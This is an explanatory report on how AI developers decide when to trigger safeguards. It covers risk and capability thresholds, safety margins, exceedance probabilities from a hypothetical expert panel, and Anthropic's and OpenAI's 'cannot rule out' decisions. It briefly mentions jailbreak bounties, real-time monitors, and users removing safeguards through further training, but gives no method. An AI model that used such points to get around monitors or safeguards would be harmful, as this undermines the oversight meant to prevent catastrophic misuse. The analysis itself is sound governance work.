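# Using expert uncertainty to decide when AI safeguards are triggered

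## Thresholds, safeguards and uncertain estimates of risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers of a power grid. If a model looks dangerous enough, the company adds stronger safeguards. Nobody can measure how likely such a disaster is, because there are few past incidents to count. Estimates come largely from models of how an attack might unfold and from expert judgement, and the experts are unsure of their own numbers and disagree with each other. People also disagree about how developers and regulators should use these estimates. Some would add a cautious margin to the best single figure, some would act on the whole range of expert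 opinion, some would act whenever nobody can rule out the danger, and others would give expert probabilities little weight.

### Safeguards, and why developers fix triggers in advance

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Some safeguards govern how people use the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists filters that screen for dangerous uses, exemptions from those filters for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filters. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies. It found protections against misuse in all twelve and weight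 security in eleven.

The trigger is the stated condition under which a developer must switch safeguards on. A company could decide this model by model, but the main argument against doing so is that a developer with a finished model and competitors close behind has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a limit set beforehand guards against this motivated reasoning, though it also gives companies a reason to skew their risk estimates. Setting the limit early also leaves time to prepare safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that protections against biological and advanced cyber risks can take considerable money and time to prepare. A developer that waits for a finished model before planning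 these protections may not have them ready when they are needed.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, matched levels of ability to required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if the protections were not ready in time. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. But applying published thresholds still requires much judgement. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its conditions also contain phrases like "significantly help", and somebody has to decide whether a given model fits them.

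### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations and places extra duties on the providers of models above it. The number is easy to work out, even before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model below the threshold may have harmful abilities, while a model far above it may have only benign ones. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

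*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines capability thresholds as levels of capability at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, the company says it judged its model Astra to be the first to reach that level. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain capability thresholds.

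A risk threshold, or risk tolerance, limits harm directly by stating how probable an outcome of a given severity may be. Older industries have many such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Their Dutch counterparts cut the permitted probability a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in the number of deaths. AI developers have mostly not set such figures. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for attaching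 no probabilities to its risk tolerances.

A model's capabilities don't determine its risk alone, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, their access to it and the strength of society's defences. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect these outside factors. However, developers can test a model's capabilities far more reliably than they can estimate its risk.

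Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first define a risk threshold. Analysts would then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, the main basis for day-to-day decisions.

In a hypothetical example, the risk threshold is a 1% yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, and analysts expect two groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. The risk reaches the threshold when each attempt has about a 0.5% chance of success. Biologists can then say what capabilities a model would need to give a group that chance. If the analysts expected ten groups instead of two, the tolerable chance per attempt would fall to 0.1%, and the capability threshold would have to be stricter even though no model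 had changed.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, did a fuller calculation of this kind for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied the yearly number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They did this with and without AI, then added up the differences. Their benchmark was one billion dollars of damage, which California's law uses for a single incident and which they applied loosely to a yearly total. On their central assumptions, a model capable of a complete network intrusion would stay under that benchmark only if effective access fell to about 1.5% of what an open commercial service gives. They call their inputs illustrative and do not base their proposed trigger on the dollar figures. Their lowest proposed trigger is met when a model completes a simulated intrusion from start to finish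 at a rate distinguishable from zero. This fits the advice of Koessler and colleagues, who want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, from the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that experts at a 2025 summit discussion also had difficulty translating between risk estimates and capability thresholds.

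Every risk threshold also involves a choice between limiting the total risk and limiting the increase that AI causes. For dangers that existed before AI, such as terrorism and crime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase. Measuring that increase requires a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing.

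### Two possible errors

Whatever the threshold, a trigger leads to a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty, which can go wrong in two ways. The developer can leave safeguards off when the model is too dangerous without them (a false negative, or missed danger), or turn them on when the model would have been safe enough without them (a false positive, or needless restriction). Either error can come from a bad estimate of the risk or from a threshold in the wrong place.

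Most of the harm from a missed danger falls on people who had no part in the decision. In an epidemic, for example, most victims would be neither the developer's shareholders nor its customers. Economists call this an externality, and Koessler and colleagues give it as their reason for preferring that regulators, rather than companies, define risk thresholds.

Needless restrictions affect the developer first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of one company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI has also cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing work on its most capable models, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Users may be affected too, for example when a filter blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate question. Needless restrictions may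 also reduce safety. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument could still be right.

People with different stakes will want the trigger in different places. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that, in setting thresholds for outside audits, some parties would rather tolerate unduly burdensome audits, while others would rather tolerate a dangerous system escaping proper scrutiny. The two errors also differ in how reversible they are. A developer can lift a needless restriction after a month, having lost a month's use, but it cannot recall published weights or reverse deaths. This is a reason to lean towards caution where the possible harm is grave and permanent, though it does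 not determine how much caution is warranted.

### A panel of five experts

Suppose a developer asks five experts for the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event if it releases a certain model without safeguards. Each gives a best estimate, or point estimate, which is the number they would give if allowed only one. The five best estimates are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.8% and 5%. The risk threshold is 1%, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. This is very lenient compared with the industries that Koessler and colleagues surveyed, where the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million down to one in 100 billion.

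Experts are uncertain about the yearly probability because it depends on facts they do not know, such as how many groups would try and how much the model would help them. Percentiles express this uncertainty. An expert's 95th percentile is the value they think the true figure has a 95% chance of falling below, and their 5th percentile is the value they think it has only a 5% chance of falling below. The two together enclose a 90% interval. On this panel, each expert's 90% interval runs from one fifth of their best estimate to five times it. The best estimate is the 50th percentile, meaning the expert thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below it. The expert distribution is the full set of probabilities an expert gives to the possible values.

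A distribution gives the exceedance probability, which is the probability that the true risk is above the risk threshold. For experts B and E below, the percentiles alone determine this probability. For the others, calculating it requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. The table uses the lognormal, a common choice in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve.

| Expert | Best estimate | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Probability that the risk exceeds 1% |
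|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.5% | about 1% |
| B | 0.2% | 0.04% | 1% | 5% |
| C | 0.3% | 0.06% | 1.5% | about 11% |
| D | 0.8% | 0.16% | 4% | about 41% |
| E | 5% | 1% | 25% | 95% |

Expert D's case shows why the last column is useful. D's best estimate is below the threshold, but D thinks the actual risk is only slightly more likely than not to be below it.

The spread of these judgements has two sources. One is each expert's own uncertainty, a factor of 25 from the bottom of an interval to the top. The other is disagreement between experts, whose best estimates differ by a factor of 50. Either can be large without the other, since five experts could all give 0.3% with very wide intervals, or give very different estimates with narrow ones. Here the intervals of A and E do not overlap, so at least one of them must miss the true risk.

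Experts' uncertainty can also be divided by whether it concerns what the model can do or how much harm would follow if it can. Anterola and colleagues give figures for both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. That suggests a success rate of 20%, but with so few attempts the statistical interval runs from about 3% to 56%. For harm, they start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% interval from 100 billion to one trillion. More testing would narrow the range for the success rate (twenty successes in a hundred attempts would give about 13% to 29%), but not the range for harm, because that concerns criminals, victims and losses outside the laboratory.

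The panel's answers do not show which kind of uncertainty explains the difference between A's and E's estimates. E may think the model is much more capable than A does, in which case further tests might bring their estimates closer. Or they may agree about the model's capabilities but disagree about how many people would use it to kill, in which case further tests would change their estimates little.

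The five best estimates don't settle whether the developer should trigger the safeguards. Four are below the threshold, and the median, 0.3%, is well below it. But the mean is 1.28%, which is above the threshold, almost entirely because of E's estimate. Even A, the least worried of the five, thinks there is some chance that the risk is above 1%.

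## The case for a conservative margin over a best estimate

The simplest way to use the panel would be to settle on one best estimate and trigger the safeguards if it is above 1%, but that estimate may be too low. With a safety margin, the developer allows for this by triggering safeguards at a level of risk below the one it judges unacceptable. Usually, the developer multiplies the best estimate by a chosen factor and compares the result with the risk threshold.

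Suppose the developer takes the panel's median, 0.3%, as its best estimate. Multiplying it by 3 gives 0.9%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the safeguards stay off. Multiplying it by 5 gives 1.5%, so the safeguards go on. The decision changes at a factor of about 3.3. The developer can reach the same decisions by leaving the estimate alone and dividing the threshold instead, which lowers the trigger point to 0.33% for a factor of 3 and 0.2% for a factor of 5. Lowering the trigger point also works for capability thresholds, where the developer may have no probability to multiply.

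A margin can also be a fixed amount that the developer adds. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. Adding a fixed amount makes less sense for the panel, because the experts' estimates differ by large multiples. Adding half a percentage point would multiply expert A's estimate by six but expert E's by only 1.1.

### The engineering case

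Builders have probably always added extra strength for safety, but Hansson traces numerical safety factors only to the nineteenth century. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. An engineer who applies a factor of 2 to a bridge designs it to bear twice the largest load it is expected to carry.

Engineers have since developed probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of failure directly. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both this method and safety factors. They find probabilistic assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure achieves. But in most applications there is too much uncertainty for it to yield an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable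 for dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability.

Hansson's earlier paper explains what such dangers look like. On the standard account, a safety factor compensates for five sources of failure:

- loads higher than the engineers foresaw
- materials worse than they foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design.

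Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probability distributions. The other three sources concern mistakes in the theory or its use, and it is hard to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is wrong.

A risk estimate for an AI model can fail in the same ways. More groups may attempt an attack than the analysts expected, or the defences may be weaker. The analysts may misunderstand what stops attackers today, overlook a route to harm, or make an error in a spreadsheet. An expert's 90% interval may not allow for any of these mistakes if the expert has thought only about the routes in the risk model.

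Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic analysis puts the chance of its sinking extremely low and shows that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved, money that could save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still include the lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats, which are cheap compared with a ship. It is less decisive for a safeguard that blocks a lot of legitimate research, and it doesn't determine how large the margin should be.

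A margin also cannot absorb very large mistakes. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argue that adjusting the separate safety factors in the European structural codes affects serviceability and cost, while gross errors in design or construction pose the greatest risk to the public. A bridge built with a factor of 2 can carry a load 50% above the expected maximum, but it may still fall if somebody leaves out a support. Similarly, a factor of 5 protects against a risk estimate that is three times too low, but not against one a hundred times too low.

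Even where probabilities do exist, the margin rule has another advantage, because it uses only the best estimate and so doesn't require choosing a distribution. Engineers often have too little data on a material to tell which of several distributions describes it. Hansson notes that the choice matters little in the middle of the distribution but can matter enormously at the extremes, where failures occur. For example, expert A's 90% interval ends at 0.5%. With a lognormal distribution, the probability that the true risk exceeds 10% is about one in 800,000. A log-Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, fits A's three percentiles equally well but makes that probability about one in 1,500. A has told the developer nothing that favours either distribution.

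This simplicity also makes a margin easy to use and audit. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* compares safety factors to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule takes account of reaction times, brakes and the value of arriving sooner, but a driver can follow it without calculating any of them. To check a margin rule, an auditor needs the best estimate, the factor and the threshold. With a full distribution, the auditor must also check its shape and how the developer combined the experts' estimates. The developer can also publish the factor before testing the model, like any other part of a trigger.

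Other industries use margins and probabilities together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looks at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic requirements, which a design must meet whatever probability the analysts calculate. SSM, the Swedish nuclear regulator, observes that authorities usually avoid applying probabilistic criteria strictly, because the underlying models contain so many uncertainties. Touzet and colleagues want AI governance to combine the two approaches as well, but they point out that developers don't understand the internal workings of AI models well enough to give the firm guarantees that are routine elsewhere. An AI developer would be applying a safety factor to something much less well understood than the bridge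 to which an engineer applies a factor of 2.

### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

American nuclear-weapons laboratories use a method between a fixed factor and a full probability calculation. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so the laboratories must use past tests, smaller experiments and computer models to judge whether a warhead would still work. For each critical quantity, they estimate the margin, which is the gap between the value they expect and the value at which the weapon would fail. They then divide the margin by the uncertainty in those values. A ratio well above 1 means the gap is comfortably larger than the likely error, while a ratio below 1 means the error could be as large as the whole gap.

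The panel's estimates differ by multiples, so it is easiest to work with logarithms. The threshold is 3.33 times the median estimate, and the top of each expert's interval is 5 times that expert's best estimate. The ratio is therefore:

log(3.33) / log(5) ≈ 0.75

This ratio is below 1, so the developer would trigger the safeguards. If further research narrowed the intervals until they reached only twice the best estimate, the ratio would rise to about 1.7 and the safeguards could stay off, even though the best estimate was unchanged. A fixed factor of 5 would trigger the safeguards in both cases.

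Requiring a ratio of at least 1 means using a margin whose factor equals the uncertainty. Here that factor is 5, which corresponds to the 95th percentile of the median expert's own distribution, so the method gives a reason for the factor's size. Requiring a ratio of 2 would square the factor to 25, and even expert A's estimate of 0.1% would then trigger the safeguards.

But someone still has to decide what counts as uncertainty. The calculation above includes each expert's doubt about their own estimate but not the disagreement between experts. Expert E's best estimate is almost 17 times the median, and widening the uncertainty to include it lowers the ratio to about 0.43. The weapons laboratories can also check their uncertainties against records of more than a thousand past explosions, while AI developers have nothing similar for catastrophic misuse.

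### Margins in AI policy

Proposals for AI mostly build the margin into the capability threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set thresholds at highly conservative levels and revise them as assessments and safeguards improve. It argues against waiting until a model reaches the level of a human expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and says developers should aim to stay well below that level, such as halfway to it. More generally, it recommends placing the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, meaning anything more than detectable, so that some distance remains before the increase becomes "severe".

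Raman and colleagues give two main reasons for a conservative margin. Tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and users can get around almost all existing safeguards or remove them by further training. The second reason is particularly strong for models with published weights, which the developer cannot recall. The researchers would therefore base some thresholds only on what the model could do without safeguards.

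The halfway suggestion is easy to apply to a test. If human experts score 80%, the threshold would be 40%. It is much harder to say how much safety this adds, because a model with half an expert's score might give an attacker almost no practical help, or it might supply the one step the attacker was missing. A factor of 2 on a test score has no fixed relation to the probability of an attack, unlike a factor of 2 on a bridge, which refers to the load that could break it.

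Raman and colleagues also describe a margin for studies of uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when a model helps. A developer can compare the threshold with the average uplift or, to leave a margin, with the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the threshold is 15 percentage points, and a study finds an average uplift of 10 with an interval from 2 to 18. The average is below the threshold but the upper end is above it, and in such a case Raman and colleagues call for a larger study. Four times as many participants would make the interval about half as wide, so if the average stayed at 10, the interval would run from about 6 to 14, entirely below the threshold. The margin shrinks as the evidence improves, which gives the developer a reason to collect more. However, it covers only the error from testing a limited number of people, not the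 possibility that the study's task was easier or harder than a real attack.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included buffers in both compute and time. The company committed to testing a model whenever its effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and also every three months, to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. The buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that a model that only just avoided the warning in one round should still be short of the dangerous level at the next. The 2024 revision kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months. It also called for informal forecasts of whether further training or better testing would raise the results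 before the next round, which left more of the margin to the staff's judgement.

Several developers now build in a margin by using more than one threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), tiers such as medium, high and critical trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. In Microsoft's framework, for example, the medium tier covers a model that gives someone with a doctorate some help in developing a known weapon, while the critical tier includes one that makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver such a weapon. But the brief notes that nobody has defined "significant" uplift precisely. This makes it hard to tell how far apart the tiers are, or whether one company's margin is larger than another's.

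Measure 4.1 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include a safety margin when they determine whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarizes the duty as quantifying a margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in the evaluations and for the risk that safeguards might fail. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and reassess the model.

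Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and must describe and justify them. This gives them much more freedom than a builder has under a structural code. Two companies could both document a justification, yet apply different margins to the same estimate and reach opposite decisions.

### Is the factor arbitrary?

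The panel shows why critics call the factor arbitrary. Factors of 3 and 5 both sound cautious but lead to opposite decisions, and the margin rule gives no reason to choose one over the other. Engineers make the same complaint about their own field. *The traditional factor of safety*, an article on dams, describes the factors as round numbers that lump together uncertainties from various sources and do little to show which matter most.

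Defenders can fairly reply that the alternatives also require someone to choose a number. A developer that uses the full distribution must decide what probability of exceedance it will accept, and the 1% risk threshold was also a choice. But some engineering safety factors have a further defence. Clausen and Cantwell describe how they have changed gradually over a long history, presumably in response to accidents and new research, so good reasons may support their present values even where nobody remembers those reasons. A factor of 5 for mass-casualty risk from AI has no such history.

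A better reply is to tie the factor to what people know. *The Adjustable Factor of Safety*, another paper on dams, finds fixed factors unsatisfactory and proposes linking them to how much is known about the structure. For AI, a regulator could publish a schedule with a large factor for a model that has had only automated tests and a smaller one for a model that has also been through a well-designed uplift study. The numbers would still involve judgement, but the regulator would choose them before anyone knew which model they would affect. The schedule should also let the factor rise when research reveals a greater risk. Clausen and Cantwell point out that toxicologists may learn that people are much more sensitive to a substance than rats are, in which case the right factor is larger.

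### Does a margin hide disagreement?

A median of 0.3% doesn't show whether the experts agree. If all five had given 0.3%, a factor of 3 would have led to the same decision as it does on the actual panel. Expert E could also raise their estimate from 5% to 50% without changing the median or the decision. *Factor Of Safety In Design Of Timber Structures* describes a similar problem in engineering. In its example, the true factor of safety is most likely between 2 and 2.5, but nearly all values fall between 1 and 4, and a factor of 1 leaves no reserve. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, warns that safety factors can create a false feeling of security for this kind of reason, and argues for combining them with probabilities.

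A margin can even permit more than the data support. Clausen and Cantwell describe a hypothetical case where rats show no harm from a substance at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by the usual factor of 10 gives a supposedly safe human dose of 0.4. But combining the statistical uncertainty in the rat study with the uncertainty about how people compare with rats gives a range for the highest harmless dose that starts at about 0.15, less than half of what the rule of thumb allows. On the panel, a factor of 3 leaves the safeguards off even though expert E thinks there is a 95% chance that the risk is above the threshold.

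The developer could publish all five estimates beside its decision. Outsiders would then see the disagreement, but it still wouldn't affect whether the safeguards are triggered. Or the developer could use the mean, 1.28%, as its best estimate. This would trigger the safeguards without any margin, but expert E would effectively decide for the panel. The choice between median and mean therefore matters more here than the choice between factors of 3 and 5. The most promising reply is to use a larger factor when experts disagree more. The ratio of margin to uncertainty does this if the uncertainty includes their disagreement. But the developer would then be using much of the information in a full distribution, and the rule would lose some of the simplicity that was a reason to choose it.

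### What happens when margins multiply?

Several people may each add a margin without knowing about the others. Toxicologists combine margins openly. Clausen and Cantwell report that they commonly divide a dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, for a combined factor of 100. Toxicologists can apply further factors for short studies or missing data. The extra caution is harder to see in structural engineering. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, from the Technical University of Munich, looks for "hidden safety", which arises because design codes use simplified models that often err on the cautious side.

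The same thing can happen in a risk estimate for AI. Suppose the panel's 0.3% comes from two groups a year attempting an attack, each with a 0.15% chance of success. Multiplying the final estimate by 3 gives 0.9%, which doesn't trigger the safeguards. But if one analyst triples the number of groups and another triples the chance of success, the estimate rises by a factor of 9 that nobody chose, to six groups at 0.45% each, or 2.7%, well above the threshold.

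Multiplying the margins also exaggerates the uncertainty, since the inputs are unlikely to all be far too low at once. Suppose that the 95th percentile of each input is three times its best estimate, and that the inputs are independent and lognormal. For two inputs, the 95th percentile of their product is then about 4.7 times the best estimate, while multiplying the margins gives 9 times. For three inputs, it is about 6.7 times, compared with 27. The difference would be smaller if the inputs tended to be wrong in the same direction, for example because the same analyst had underestimated all of them.

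An AI developer that is too cautious imposes needless restrictions. In *Safety Factors*, Hansson compares safety reserves to the extra strength of a tree's trunk. A sturdy tree survives storms better, but it may lose the competition for light to a taller, thinner one.

The usual remedy is to use best estimates throughout the calculation and openly apply one margin at the end. This works only if the experts don't add margins of their own, which they may do. Suppose the median expert thinks the risk is 0.1% but reports 0.3% to be on the safe side, and the developer then applies a factor of 5. That would have raised 0.1% to 0.5%, which is too low to trigger the safeguards, but it raises 0.3% to 1.5%, which triggers them. The developer restricts the model because the total margin is a factor of 15 instead of the 5 it intended. A developer that plans to add a margin therefore needs to tell its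 experts before asking them for estimates.

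## The case for acting whenever a threshold cannot be ruled out

A developer needs an estimate of the risk to apply a safety margin, including the one in the EU's Code of Practice, but not to apply the rule-out standard. With that standard, the developer switches on safeguards unless the evidence rules out that the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic described such a rule in *Activating ASL-3 protections* when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Under this rule, a model needs stronger protections if it has reached a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it.

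### The burden of proof

Under the opposite rule, developers would switch on safeguards only once the evidence showed a model was dangerous. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but they give developers different incentives to test. A developer that does little testing will find little evidence of danger, so under the opposite rule it could release its model without safeguards. Under the rule-out standard, it would have to keep the safeguards on until it had done enough testing to justify removing them. It is reasonable to put this burden on the developer, which has the best access to the model and decides how much to spend on tests. Drug regulators similarly require manufacturers to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

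Determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The rule keeps safeguards on while testing continues, and the developer can remove them later if they prove unnecessary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes a similar case in *Risky Business*, which praises OpenAI for classifying a model as high-risk without definitive evidence.

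### A rule with an unstated probability

No test can exclude danger completely. If "ruled out" meant a probability of zero, every model would need every safeguard. In practice, a developer treats a threshold as ruled out when it thinks the probability that the model has crossed it is low enough. The rule is therefore:

switch on safeguards if P(the model has crossed the threshold) > p

This is an exceedance rule, but the developers don't say what p is.

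Whether an expert would consider the danger ruled out depends on p, the unstated probability below which it counts as ruled out. The five experts on the panel, A to E, put the probability that the risk exceeds 1% at about 1%, 5%, 11%, 41% and 95%. If p is 10%, A and B would consider the danger ruled out. If p is 3%, only A would, and if p is 0.5%, none of them would. In all three cases, a developer could truthfully say that it acts whenever it cannot rule out the danger.

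The value of p should depend on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a needless restriction. If it would be 99 times as bad, safeguards that work are worth having whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. If it would be only 9 times as bad, the figure is 10%. If a developer doesn't state p, outsiders have to guess how it weighs the two errors.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with ASL-2 protections. The ASL-3 threshold was an earlier version of the threshold for weapons help to people with basic technical training, and it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

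Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model before it knew whether the model would need them. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the new protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice running them.

Anthropic published its evidence in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. In other tests, the models had to work through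 long virology tasks on their own or answer questions about biological weapons.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan scores compared with the control group | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | Risk acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times |
| First virology task | 55% | 83% | Ruled out below 50%, threshold reached above 80% |
| Second virology task | 63.5% | 72% | The same |
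| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Threshold reached at 27 of 33 |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible because the groups were so small. The system card gives a range of 13 percentage points on either side of the average scores for Opus 4 and the control group. At the extremes of those ranges, the Opus 4 score could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times the control group's. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true ratio could plausibly be above the limit of 2.8. Deloitte's experts also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

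Sonnet 4's case was less clear than the final decision suggests. It scored above 50% on both virology tasks, so by Anthropic's own limits those tests did not rule out that it had reached the threshold. The scores fell in a middle zone that called for further evaluation. Anthropic stressed that they were below the upper limit, and it relied on the other evidence, including Deloitte's finding that the model performed much like Sonnet 3.7. The decision is defensible, but Anthropic had to use its own judgement because the numerical limits did not settle the question.

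The safeguards for Opus 4 included language models that checked users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get around a model's safeguards. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, the limit gives the company more time to notice a theft. Anthropic called the decision provisional and said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

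Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although its 2023 version had promised a definition by this stage. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, outsiders cannot assess a claim that a model is below a threshold without knowing the threshold.

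### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can use a computer terminal and connect to outside apps. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*, the safeguards included always-on monitors and training the model to refuse some requests for information with both peaceful and harmful uses. OpenAI later described its decision on gpt-5-thinking, one of its GPT-5 models, in almost the same words as the system card.

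The test results do not fully explain the decision. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post by an outside critic of the companies' testing, found that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High. OpenAI may have been more worried about an agent with new tools and a wider audience, or less willing to accept the same doubt. The post also notes that the rating meant OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards worked, whereas it had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities.

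OpenAI first used the High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026, for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* had rated an earlier coding model below High but said OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold soon. The *GPT-5.3-Codex system card* says OpenAI gave the new model a High rating because it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that it did. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. Some advanced capabilities were available only to trusted users.

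OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but the system card says only that the model might have reached that level. The company uses the same safeguards either way, but anyone using the rating as evidence of what AI can do could mistake a precaution taken under uncertainty for a test result.

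### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

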